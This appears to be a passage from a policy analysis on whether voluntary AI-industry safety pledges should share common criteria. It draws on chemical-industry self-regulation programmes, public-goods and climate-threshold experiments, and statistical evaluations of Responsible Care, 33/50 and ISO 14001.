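The chemical industry shows how a pledge can reassure people without leading companies to improve. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that the business scholar Andrew King and a colleague found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others much less after the Responsible Care programme began. King's other research found that the programme had not led its members to improve. He worries that such programmes gain "undue credence" with stakeholders and regulators. Investors may have had other reasons to react less, but if the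 programme also reassured legislators, the threat of a law would have weakened even though members had not improved.

### The case for letting companies differ

These four effects favor shared criteria, but shared criteria can be worse than none if the companies adopt them too early or choose them badly.

Criteria may measure the wrong thing. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common threshold for the risk that an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, but concluded that the evidence was too limited. An attacker has to complete several stages, such as planning, acquiring materials and delivering the weapon, and the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 2 percent chance of carrying out the plan, or 1 percent overall. A model that makes correct planning certain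 raises the total to only 2 percent. A model that instead raises the chance of carrying out the plan to 20 percent raises the total to 10 percent.

The available tests mostly cover the early stages. Models score near the maximum on questions about planning and about 52 percent on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, on which experts score 22 percent. If companies had agreed to apply extra safeguards once a model matched experts on that test, they would already have to apply them. Yet trials that cover more of the process have found small and uncertain gains. Companies with private criteria have to choose from the same set of poor tests, but they may choose different ones. With a single common measure, the whole industry makes the same mistake at once, and every company has an incentive to do well on the test whether or not that reduces the risk.

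Some good conduct is also hard to write down. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, give the example of Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer whose success depends partly on bonuses that both managers and workers consider fair. No one can write a manual that defines exactly what a fair bonus is for a particular worker in a particular year. A promise to act quickly when a model behaves strangely may be similarly hard to specify, because a company could satisfy any written version of it and still miss an important warning.

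If every signatory has to agree on the shared criteria, the least willing one determines how strict they are. Suppose five companies would cut their emissions by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units on their own, or 30 in total. The strictest common target all five would accept is 2 units each. If the more ambitious companies then see no reason to exceed it, the total falls to 10. A lax standard can also drive good companies away. In *Choosing the Right Eco-Label for Your Product*, Delmas and Nairn-Birch mention Ecover, a Belgian maker of cleaning products, which boycotted the European Union's eco-label in 2009 because it thought lax standards had let in poor performers.

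A very easy common standard doesn't help buyers much. Harbaugh and colleagues note that buyers sometimes learn less from a known standard than from an unknown one. In their example with a single label, this happens if more than about 87 percent of products can meet the standard, because buyers then learn very little from a product's passing.

Common criteria can fit some companies badly and can protect large ones. A set of tests that costs $20 million takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% from one with $100 million. Lenox mentions antitrust experts who fear that leading companies use self-regulation to force out cheaper rivals. Companies that complain about common criteria may also be acting out of self-interest, because those that could not meet a clear standard benefit from the confusion that separate criteria create.

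Perhaps the best argument for variety is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work. If five companies try five methods, the industry may discover a good one that a committee would never have chosen. But if each company also defines and measures success in its own way, all five can report that their method worked, and the industry learns nothing because nobody can compare the results. The argument therefore supports different methods and thresholds but gives little support to different measures.

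### Compromises

Companies can share some criteria and not others. Four compromises come up often, and they deal with different parts of the problem.

| Compromise | Cheapest reading | Rivals' doubts | Customers' doubts | Government's doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common floor, freedom above it | Cured up to the floor | Cured for breaches of the floor | Partly cured | Cured for the floor |
| Common measure, different thresholds | Visible but not cured | Cured if thresholds are public | Mostly cured | Partly cured |
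| Criteria for each type of company | Cured within each type | Cured within each type | Partly cured | Mostly cured |
| Comply or explain | Partly cured | Cured for unexplained departures | Barely cured | Partly cured |

With a common floor, every company has to meet the same minimum but may promise more. Rivals and the government can see when a company falls below it. Customers know the minimum to expect from any member, but they can't tell which members do better, and promises beyond the floor are hard for anyone to check. The least willing signatory may still decide where the floor is.

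With a common measure, each company sets its own threshold but reports its results in the same units. If the thresholds are public, rivals can check each release against what that company promised. Suppose honest companies exceed their own thresholds 5 percent of the time and cheaters do so 80 percent of the time. A release above the company's own threshold then implies an 80 percent chance of cheating, as it would under a shared threshold. A company can still choose a threshold so lenient that it never has to do anything, but everyone can see how lenient it is. The government can see how the whole industry is doing, although it still has to decide how bad the results must be before it legislates.

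A government can supply the measure itself. Lenox's example is America's Toxic Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic emissions that factories report each year. It lets outsiders compare companies regardless of what those companies have promised. This compromise also preserves the benefits of experimenting, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the measure, so it would not help much with biological risk, where no adequate measure exists yet. Anterola and colleagues use "harmonisation" to mean a shared measure combined with a common minimum standard, with any company free to set stricter thresholds for itself.

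Separate criteria for each type of company address the problem that one set may not suit them all. Wang and colleagues recommend that future AI commitments be clearly defined and suited to companies' roles. Companies that train models could have different duties from companies that sell access to models made by others. But each company then has an incentive to claim that it belongs to the type with the easiest duties. Customers also have more standards to learn, which brings back some of the confusion about labels. If the types become so narrow that each contains only one company, each company is again using its own criteria.

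Under "comply or explain", a company follows a common rule or publishes its reasons for departing from it. British listed companies follow their corporate governance code this way. This lets an unusual company do something sensible that the rule's drafters did not foresee, while rivals can treat an unexplained departure as a breach. Explained departures are harder to judge because cheaters can write explanations too, so somebody has to read the explanations and reject the bad ones. Investors with a lot of money at stake might do this, but most customers won't.

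American law on chemical accidents takes a related approach, requiring plants to follow the same steps instead of reaching the same result. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe a rule under which each plant's managers must list its chemicals, identify how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. The plans can differ as much as the plants do. An inspector can easily tell whether a plant has a plan, but must know the plant well to judge whether the plan would work. A company that wants to spend little can still write a cheap plan.

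## Laboratory experiments on pledges, uncertain targets and unequal players

Economists can test models like these by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of them. The volunteers may be more generous or more spiteful than the companies in the models.

### The public goods game

Most of these experiments build on the public goods game. Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, used a simple version with three players. Each receives 20 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot pays half a point to each of the three, including those who gave nothing. A player therefore earns:

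20 − own contribution + 0.5 × total contributions

| Who contributes | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| All three give 20 | 30 | – |
| Two give 20 | 20 | 40 |
| One gives 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Nobody gives anything | – | 20 |

A contributed point brings the group 1.5 points but returns only half a point to the player who gave it, so a player who cares only about money should give nothing, whatever the others do. If all three give nothing, they earn 20 each instead of 30. When Reuben and Riedl's players could not punish each other, free riding was fairly common from the start and grew steadily.

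Many pledges resemble a different game, in which contributions achieve nothing until they reach a target. In a version that Milinski and colleagues published in 2008, six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep the money they have left; otherwise, they may lose it all.

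If all six players give €2 a round, they just reach the target and each keeps €20. If nobody gives anything and failure carries a 90 percent chance of loss, each keeps €4 on average. When a group is exactly on course, each player has good reason to keep giving, because the group will fail if one stops and nobody makes up the difference. But a player who expects the others to stop would waste money by continuing. Cooperation therefore depends on players trusting each other to keep giving, much like the five-company pledge that needed four members.

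Whether groups reach the target also depends on how likely the players are to lose their money if they fail. Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel report in *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate* that half of Milinski's groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90 percent, one in ten did at 50 percent, and none did at 10 percent. At 10 percent, players who gave nothing could expect to keep €36, so it made sense for the group to miss the target.

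### When nobody knows how much is enough

Everyone in that game knew that €120 would be enough. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know the threshold.

In their experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every player in the group. In some groups, everyone knew that each player would lose €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. In others, the players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked it after they had contributed. Two further sets of groups played the same games, but with a loss that could be anything from €10 to €20.

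Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Neither was binding.

| What the players knew | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and size of loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
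| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who didn't know the threshold pledged more than players who did, but gave about half as much. Of those who knew it, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged, while roughly four in five of those who didn't gave less. Their most common contribution was ten chips, the number a player would give by contributing all the cheap chips and none of the expensive ones.

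The payoffs explain most of this. With a known threshold of 150, a player who holds back one expensive chip from a group that would otherwise reach it exactly saves €1 and loses more than €15. With an unknown threshold, once the group has contributed 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. Every chip also pays that player €0.05, so an expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.20. The chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the players again face the ordinary public goods game.

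Players don't have to know the threshold exactly. If they knew it to within 15 chips, each chip in that range would lower the chance of the loss by about 6.7 percentage points, and so would return €1.05 to the player who gave it, slightly more than it cost. A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour did change sharply around the point their theory predicted. Players cooperated when the uncertainty was small but not when it was large.

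Groups with an unknown threshold could have set a target of 200 chips, enough to remove the risk. About a third of the players proposed this. Others told the researchers that a lower number would be more credible and so more likely to persuade people to contribute. But a group lost nothing by missing a target its members had only proposed, and each player could still save money by giving less.

This suggests that a common threshold in a pledge helps most when missing it has a consequence. A government could create that consequence by announcing what result would lead it to legislate. Without a consequence, an agreed number may work no better than the targets in this experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A country that would lose more from the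 restrictions than it gained by free riding had a reason to join, as long as it expected others to join too.

### Whether review changes conduct

Under the Paris climate agreement, countries choose their own pledges and then review each other's progress. The prospect of review is meant to make countries promise more and do more of what they promised. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this with 195 German students in groups of five.

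Each student had 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones, at the same prices as before. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Above 50, the chance of the loss fell steadily to zero at 100. In this range, an expensive chip cost €1 and returned €0.45 to the player who gave it, so every player was tempted to free ride. The players proposed targets, and the median became the group's target. They then made pledges and contributed in two stages.

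In three of the four treatments, the players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw the average grades. The grades did not affect earnings. Players gave them after the pledges in one treatment, between the two contribution stages in another, and at the end in the third.

Review affected proposed targets and pledges more than contributions. The average proposed target rose from about 79 chips to about 92 when review came either straight after the pledges or at the end. Pledges also rose, though the evidence for this was weaker. Contributions didn't rise by a statistically significant amount in any treatment. The largest difference was in groups that knew they would be graded at the end, which contributed 19 percent more than groups without review. Their average chance of the loss was 62 percent, compared with 84 percent without review. A gap of that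 size would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the effect may not be real.

Barrett and Dannenberg also found no direct effect of review on contributions, only an indirect one through higher targets. Players in groups with higher targets tended to pledge more, and those who pledged more or expected more from others tended to give more. Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but contributions from those who pledged a lot ranged from very little to a lot.

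Players gave worse grades once they could compare pledges with contributions. When they had seen only pledges, the average grade was a generous 2.1, and bigger pledges earned better grades. At the end, the average was 3.6, and of two players who had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more tended to get the worse grade. Players also graded themselves more kindly than others did. In the final review, they gave themselves an average of 2.4, even though everyone could see exactly how many chips each player had given. A company that assesses its own safety tests has much more room to grade itself generously.

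A single free rider could greatly reduce a group's total. Barrett and Dannenberg counted players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. Groups that ended with at least 75 chips had an average of 0.09 such players, and groups that ended with 50 or fewer had 1.66. The other players saw these low contributions and cut their own in the second stage.

In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication didn't change how committed free riders behaved, but it made cooperative players more willing to carry on when the group had fallen behind.

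The Max Planck Society's *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection* describes a later experiment by Milinski, Innocenti and colleagues in which groups of six played for ten rounds towards a fixed target. Repeated damage did not reliably lead the players to cooperate more. This is reason to doubt that a series of minor accidents would be enough to make an industry keep its pledges.

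### Unequal players and fair shares

All the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments had the same money and faced the same costs. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues made some players richer than others. In their experiment, 240 students played Milinski's game in groups of six, with a 50 percent chance of loss.

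A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took €2 a round from every player. In the other half, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the rest, so three players entered the fourth round with €28 and three with €40. The common account then held €36 in every group. Players in some groups could also make nonbinding announcements of what they planned to give, after the third round and again after the seventh.

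| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups reached the target | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made success harder, and announcements seem to have removed most of the difference. But with only ten groups per treatment, a gap at least as large as five successful groups against two would arise about 17 percent of the time even if inequality had no effect. If announcements had no effect, an improvement at least as large as that from two to six would arise about 8 percent of the time.

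Unequal groups had difficulty deciding how much each player should give. If everyone gave €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, the group would reach the target, but the rich players would finish with €26 each and the poor ones with €14. A poor player who gave nothing and gambled on keeping €28 could also expect €14, so this split gave the poor no reason to cooperate. If each rich player instead gave €20 over those rounds and each poor player €8, everyone would finish with €20, which is more than the poor could expect from gambling and the same as the rich could expect.

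Successful groups came close to this arrangement. Over the whole game, including the rounds the computer played, their rich and poor members each contributed about €20. In groups that failed, the rich contributed €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups also gave more early in the game, contributing €3.17 in the fourth round compared with €2.06 in groups that failed.

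Rich and poor players differed on what was fair. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should have given more in the rounds that the players controlled. In their earlier paper on the experiment, Tavoni and colleagues concluded that every successful group had agreed on what was fair, while members of failing groups often disagreed. They also listed rules that countries have proposed for sharing the work of cutting emissions, including equal emissions per person, equal percentage cuts, and costs in proportion to national income. Each rule favours different countries, just as different criteria for an AI pledge would favour different companies.

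Differences between players don't always hurt, however. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, ran a similar experiment in which some players stood to lose more than others from a catastrophe. Those groups succeeded more often than groups of identical players. Reuben and Riedl cite seven studies of unequal endowments in ordinary public goods games. Three found that inequality lowered contributions, two found that it raised them and two found that it made no difference.

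### Which rule the players enforce

In many public goods experiments, players can pay to reduce the earnings of a member who gives too little. This punishment works well in groups of identical players, where equal contributions are an obvious rule. Reuben and Riedl studied what rule players would enforce in groups whose members differed.

They first asked 225 students who were not playing how much each player should give. The students largely agreed when the players in the example were identical, but disagreed considerably when one player had more money or gained more from the common pot. Their answers also depended on which of these differences the players had.

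Reuben and Riedl had 210 people play in groups of three. Without punishment, free riding spread in every kind of group. With punishment, some groups of every kind reached full contributions. In the rest, players enforced a rule about how much to give relative to each other, which depended on what made one player different. The last column below shows payoffs calculated from the payoff formula for a case in which everyone gives the maximum allowed.

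| What made one player different | Rule that groups tended to follow | Earnings at the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points instead of 20, free to give them all | Contributions in proportion to endowment | 40 each |
| 40 points instead of 20, but able to give only 20 | Equal contributions | 50 for the richer player, 30 for the others |
| 0.75 points back from each point in the pot instead of 0.5 | Equal contributions | 45 for the player who gains more, 30 for the others |

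When the players differed in wealth, they mostly enforced the same rule, even if that rule left the richer player ahead. When they differed in how much they gained from the pot, each tended to enforce the rule that suited that player. If the same holds for companies, signatories may find it easier to agree on a rule that adjusts for size than on one that adjusts for how much each gains from the pledge.

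Disagreement about the rule can turn into a feud. Reuben and Riedl report that in a study by Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), groups whose members gained different amounts from the public good earned less than groups of identical players, because more people retaliated against whoever had punished them. Nikiforakis and colleagues attributed this to conflicting ideas about how much each player should have given. In an earlier experiment by Reuben and Riedl, players who gained little from the public good were reluctant to give more after others punished them.

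Without shared criteria, a company that criticises a rival for breaking a pledge runs the same risk of retaliation. Agreeing on a rule in advance might prevent this, but neither experiment compared groups with and without such a rule.

### From students to companies

The sums at stake in these games were small. In the review experiment, a player could take home at most €38.50. A company that delays a product may lose millions, and its managers answer to shareholders. Those managers may care less about fairness than students who share a room with the people they are letting down. Large companies may therefore not behave like the rich players who gave extra in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment.

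The collapse of cooperation under an unknown threshold probably applies better to companies, because it doesn't depend on players being kind or fair. Players who cared only about money would have contributed nothing in those groups, while the students gave 77 chips. Companies that act like the profit-seeking firms in economic models would therefore contribute less than the students did.

Companies may have an advantage over the students, who met for one session and knew that the game would end. Companies may deal with each other for decades and have reputations to protect. But they can also use that time to lobby, reinterpret what they promised or leave the pledge, which the students could not do.

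These experiments also leave out the background threat of regulation. When a group missed its threshold, the loss followed automatically or was decided by chance, whereas a government may overlook a failed pledge or decide not to act.

The main limitation of these experiments as evidence about shared criteria is that the players always had a common measure: they contributed chips, points or euros, which everyone could count. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real climate pledges were less comparable. Before the Paris conference, some countries promised to limit total emissions, others emissions per unit of output and others emissions relative to a forecast, so it was hard to tell whether similar countries were promising similar sacrifices.

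Review had little effect on contributions even though every player could see who had kept a promise. It would probably have less effect on companies whose promises nobody can compare, unless attention from customers and investors made up for it. To test directly whether a common measure matters, a researcher could give half the groups a public count of contributions and let players in the other half report their own in units they choose.

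## Statistical evaluations of voluntary environmental programmes

Most evaluations of American programmes rely on the Toxic Release Inventory, because companies must report to it whether or not they have joined a pledge. Since 1987, any plant with at least ten full-time employees has had to report if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds.

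### How the studies work

Raw totals are a poor basis for comparison, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others and large plants usually release more than small ones. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, weighted each chemical by the size of the spill that triggers an emergency report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated, for each branch of the chemical industry in each year, how much a plant of a given size would normally release:

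expected releases = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

Size is the number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are the values that best fit the plants in that branch. A plant's score is the difference between its actual and expected releases. For example, if paint plants with 100 employees normally release 50 weighted pounds and one releases 70, it is 20 above expectation. King and Lenox put these differences on a common scale to compare plants in different branches, such as a paint plant and a fertiliser plant.

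Even with a good measure, selection effects can make a programme look worse or better than it is. If companies with serious pollution problems join for protection, members may do badly even though the programme helps them.

One remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Researchers measure how much members' releases changed after the programme began and subtract the change at other plants over the same period. This removes any constant gap between the two groups, but the estimate is biased if the groups were already improving at different rates.

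Another remedy is to use an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join but is otherwise unrelated to how much a particular plant pollutes. Suppose a company joins because it owns several large plants in Texas. Its small plant in Ohio becomes a member too, for reasons that have little to do with the Ohio plant itself. Researchers can then compare plants like that one with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join. The method works only if the Texas plants are not connected to the Ohio plant's pollution in some other way, which may not be true if the company manages all its plants badly.

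### Responsible Care before outside audits

Between 1980 and 1990, the decade of the Bhopal accident, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent. In industry polls, people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In 1989 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme started by its Canadian counterpart, and made it a condition of membership.

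The American version had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes defined what members had to do but set no common measure or threshold for their results. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or using less office paper. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

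King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. Members tended to be larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals. They also tended to pollute more than expected for their size and sector, which is consistent with adverse selection, although they may have reported their releases more carefully. However, the membership did not get worse over time, and King and Lenox found no surge in dirty companies joining and no sign that clean ones were leaving.

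Between 1990 and 1996, members of Responsible Care improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members of similar size, visibility and pollution. The difference was statistically significant, but not when King and Lenox used fixed effects, which in practice meant comparing each company with itself in other years. This test is stricter, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, because a company that was a member throughout provides no contrast. The estimates were negative in both tests, so they give no sign that Responsible Care helped, but they are too uncertain to establish that it did harm.

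The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about two points among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect, because the comparison treats improvement that the programme caused as if it would have happened anyway. The threat of a law creates the same problem, since it gives both groups a reason to improve.

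Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to join Responsible Care. One set of instruments drew on the characteristics of a company's other plants, and another included whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the effect was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. Members' plants could still have been getting cleaner, but more slowly than they would have outside the programme.

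A pledge could have this effect if it reassured people who would otherwise have pressured the company. King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of insurance, since a company could cite it after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. But the size of the estimate depends on the instrumental variables used. Companies that joined the association early may differ from their competitors in ways that also affect their pollution.

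Toxic releases were also only part of what members had promised to improve. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes interviews at 16 medium-sized companies in the programme. At some, Responsible Care had only improved records of what the company already did, while managers at others described a "whole new way of thinking". All 16 had begun to audit the safety of the companies that transported their chemicals, and a handful had stopped using distributors that did not meet the programme's criteria. Studies of factory emissions would not detect these changes. But the interviews had no comparison group, and managers may have exaggerated.

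### Responsible Care after outside audits

The association changed the programme in 2002. Its vice president for Responsible Care told the *Duke Chronicle*, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that the association was taking his research and other criticism seriously (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). By then, government rules also covered 75 percent of the activities in the original codes, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. A company that followed those codes was therefore mostly doing what the law already required.

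The new version required every member to have a system for setting environmental and safety goals, pursuing them and checking the results. From 2005, members also had to hire accredited auditors to inspect their headquarters and some of their plants. Each member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

This change provides a better test than the original programme did. Companies had chosen to join, but the association imposed certification on all of them at about the same time. Researchers could therefore compare the change at members' plants with the change at other chemical plants. The 2013 paper, a preliminary draft, makes a simple version of this comparison for 935 plants. The table shows approximate yearly releases to the air per plant. The figures for the "typical" plant come from the average of the logarithms, so a few very large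 plants don't dominate the result.

| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member plant | 190,000 pounds | 120,000 pounds | −37% |
| Average other plant | 98,000 pounds | 80,000 pounds | −18% |
| Typical member plant | 10,800 pounds | 5,800 pounds | −46% |
| Typical other plant | 770 pounds | 390 pounds | −50% |

The averages suggest that certification worked, but the typical plants suggest that it made no difference. An association could truthfully quote the first two rows to advertise its success. When Vidovic and colleagues controlled for other differences between plants and the general trend, the evidence in the averages became much weaker. They found some sign that members pulled ahead of non-members in 2009 and 2010, by which time all members had been audited, but a recession may also have affected the two groups differently.

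The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically significant average effect of certification on emissions under several sets of assumptions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants over the same years and reports no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

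King has been more positive. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he writes that the industry responded constructively to his criticism and that the changes seem to have helped. He cites evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the article he cites appeared in 2005, the year certification began, so it can't show what certification achieved.

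The audits may have had little effect because each company chose its own goals. A company had to show auditors that it had a management system and was making progress towards those goals. An auditor could fail a company for having no plan to reduce its emissions, but had no common limit for judging how much it emitted.

### 33/50 and its national target

The Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme had a common numerical goal of halving releases of 17 specified toxic chemicals between 1988 and 1995, as measured by the Toxic Release Inventory. However, the goal applied to the national total. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, note that no company had to adopt its own numerical target, and that companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out. More than 82 percent of participants set specific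 targets anyway, according to Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*.

The agency first invited the 509 companies with the largest releases and later extended the invitation to more than 10,000. About one in eight joined, 1,294 in all, but they accounted for 59 percent of releases in 1990. The agency reported that the country had reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early.

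Some of that reduction had other causes. The Montreal Protocol was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals. The baseline year was three years before the programme began, so cuts that companies had made before they were invited counted towards the goal. Publicity may also have contributed. Resources for the Future's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement about polluters that led some of the companies featured to approach the agency and promise to improve.

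Participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3 percent between 1990 and 1996, while non-participants cut theirs by 42.9 percent. If participants would have matched the non-participants' reduction without the programme, it accounts for 16.4 of the 59.3 percentage points, or just over a quarter of the participants' reduction.

Economists disagree about whether the EPA's 33/50 Program reduced companies' toxic releases. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and found a significant reduction after correcting for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. In a 2007 paper, Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect disappeared once they accounted for the general trend. If every company's releases fall by 10 percent a year for unrelated reasons, a participant will release less after joining than before, and in a model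 without a trend that drop will look like an effect of the programme.

Innes and Sam controlled for the trend, studied a wider range of manufacturers and still concluded that the programme reduced pollution. Their data also cast doubt on a common criticism that companies joined because they had already made most of the promised cuts. Participants in their sample had cut releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for non-participants. But companies that had done less before 1991 may have had more cheap reductions left to make.

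Innes and Sam also found that participants may have received lighter enforcement in return for joining, although the agency said they would not. The chance that a participant's plant would be inspected in a given year fell from 32 percent before the programme to 30 percent during it, while the chance for other plants rose from 25 percent to 28 percent. Companies that had recently faced enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. If they expected gentler treatment, they had a reason to cut pollution besides the common goal.

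Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied companies that had joined, comparing plants that had individually told the agency they were taking part with plants that had not. Among 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies, a plant's participation was not associated with a reduction in its releases. This is evidence against the programme, but the comparison would also show no effect if joining led a company to clean up all its plants. In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) found that participants reduced releases significantly faster than non-participants, though the difference was smaller when they used data on which companies had joined instead of which plants.

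The 33/50 programme therefore has a better record than early Responsible Care, for which neither main study found any benefit. But 33/50's effect was probably much smaller than the agency's totals suggest, and may have been zero.

### ISO 14001 and its auditors

ISO 14001 is a shared management standard. To be certified, a company must set up a system for identifying and managing its effects on the environment, and an outside auditor must approve it. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on how much a plant may emit.

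Several early studies reported that certified companies had cut waste substantially, but Vidovic and colleagues explain why those results are unreliable. One study surveyed only certified companies. In two others, the people who judged whether the standard had worked were probably the managers who had decided to adopt it.

Better evidence comes from studies that compared certified and uncertified plants over time. Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) used different methods, and both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more. Vidovic and colleagues call these the two most systematic studies. Russo (2009) found that emissions fell further the longer a plant had held its certificate. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), however, found no correlation between certification and lower emissions. In their view, the certificate was mainly a signal to outsiders that a company was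 working on its management system. This is compatible with King's claim that the management systems themselves reduced toxic waste, since a company can have such a system without certifying it.

The best-known studies of ISO 14001 found an effect and the studies of Responsible Care certification did not, which is surprising because the chemical association modelled its certification on ISO 14001. One possible reason is selection. Plants usually choose to adopt ISO 14001, and those that do may have managers who would have cut pollution anyway, whereas members of Responsible Care had to accept certification to stay in the association. The studies also measured different changes. A plant that adopts ISO 14001 may be introducing a management system and an audit together, but many members of Responsible Care already had much of the system by 2005, so certification added mainly the audit.

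### Comparing the programmes

Nash describes codes that trade associations in other industries adopted, with quite different checks and penalties. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative asked forestry and paper companies to "promote habitat diversity", among other things, and let them decide whether to have an outside check. Textile manufacturers could join Encouraging Environmental Excellence by describing their policies and efforts, and about a third of the association's members did. Many of those that joined supplied clothing brands that had their own codes of conduct.

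Chemical distributors had the strictest arrangements. Their association's Responsible Distribution Process required an outside inspection every three years, and the association had expelled nine companies that refused on-site inspections. Distributors had themselves asked for a common inspection because each manufacturer that supplied them audited them under different rules. Membership was valuable to distributors because it helped satisfy those manufacturers, much as the club account of pledges predicts.

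| Programme | Common criteria | Outside check | Sanction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1989–2001 | Management practices, but no common target for results | Optional from the mid-1990s | Expulsion possible but never used | No benefit to emissions found, and possibly harm |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Management system, with goals chosen by each company | Required | Loss of membership possible | No clear effect of certification on emissions or accidents |
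| 33/50 | Same chemicals and measure, with a national target | None specific to the programme, but emissions reports were public | None | Disputed, from no effect to a significant reduction |
| ISO 14001 | Management system, with goals chosen by each company | Required | No certificate without an audit | Mixed, with reductions in two of the stronger studies |
| Responsible Distribution Process | Management practices | Required | Expulsion, which the association used | Not measured when Nash wrote |
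| Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Broad principles and practices | Optional | Expulsion possible | Not measured when Nash wrote |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence | Statements of policy and effort | None | Peer pressure | Not measured when Nash wrote |

This comparison can't separate the effect of common criteria from that of checks and sanctions. The early version of Responsible Care and 33/50 come closest to a test of criteria, because both relied on companies' own efforts and neither imposed penalties. 33/50, which had a numerical goal, did better. But it also had the backing of a government agency, covered many industries and may have brought its participants fewer inspections, and any of these could explain the difference.

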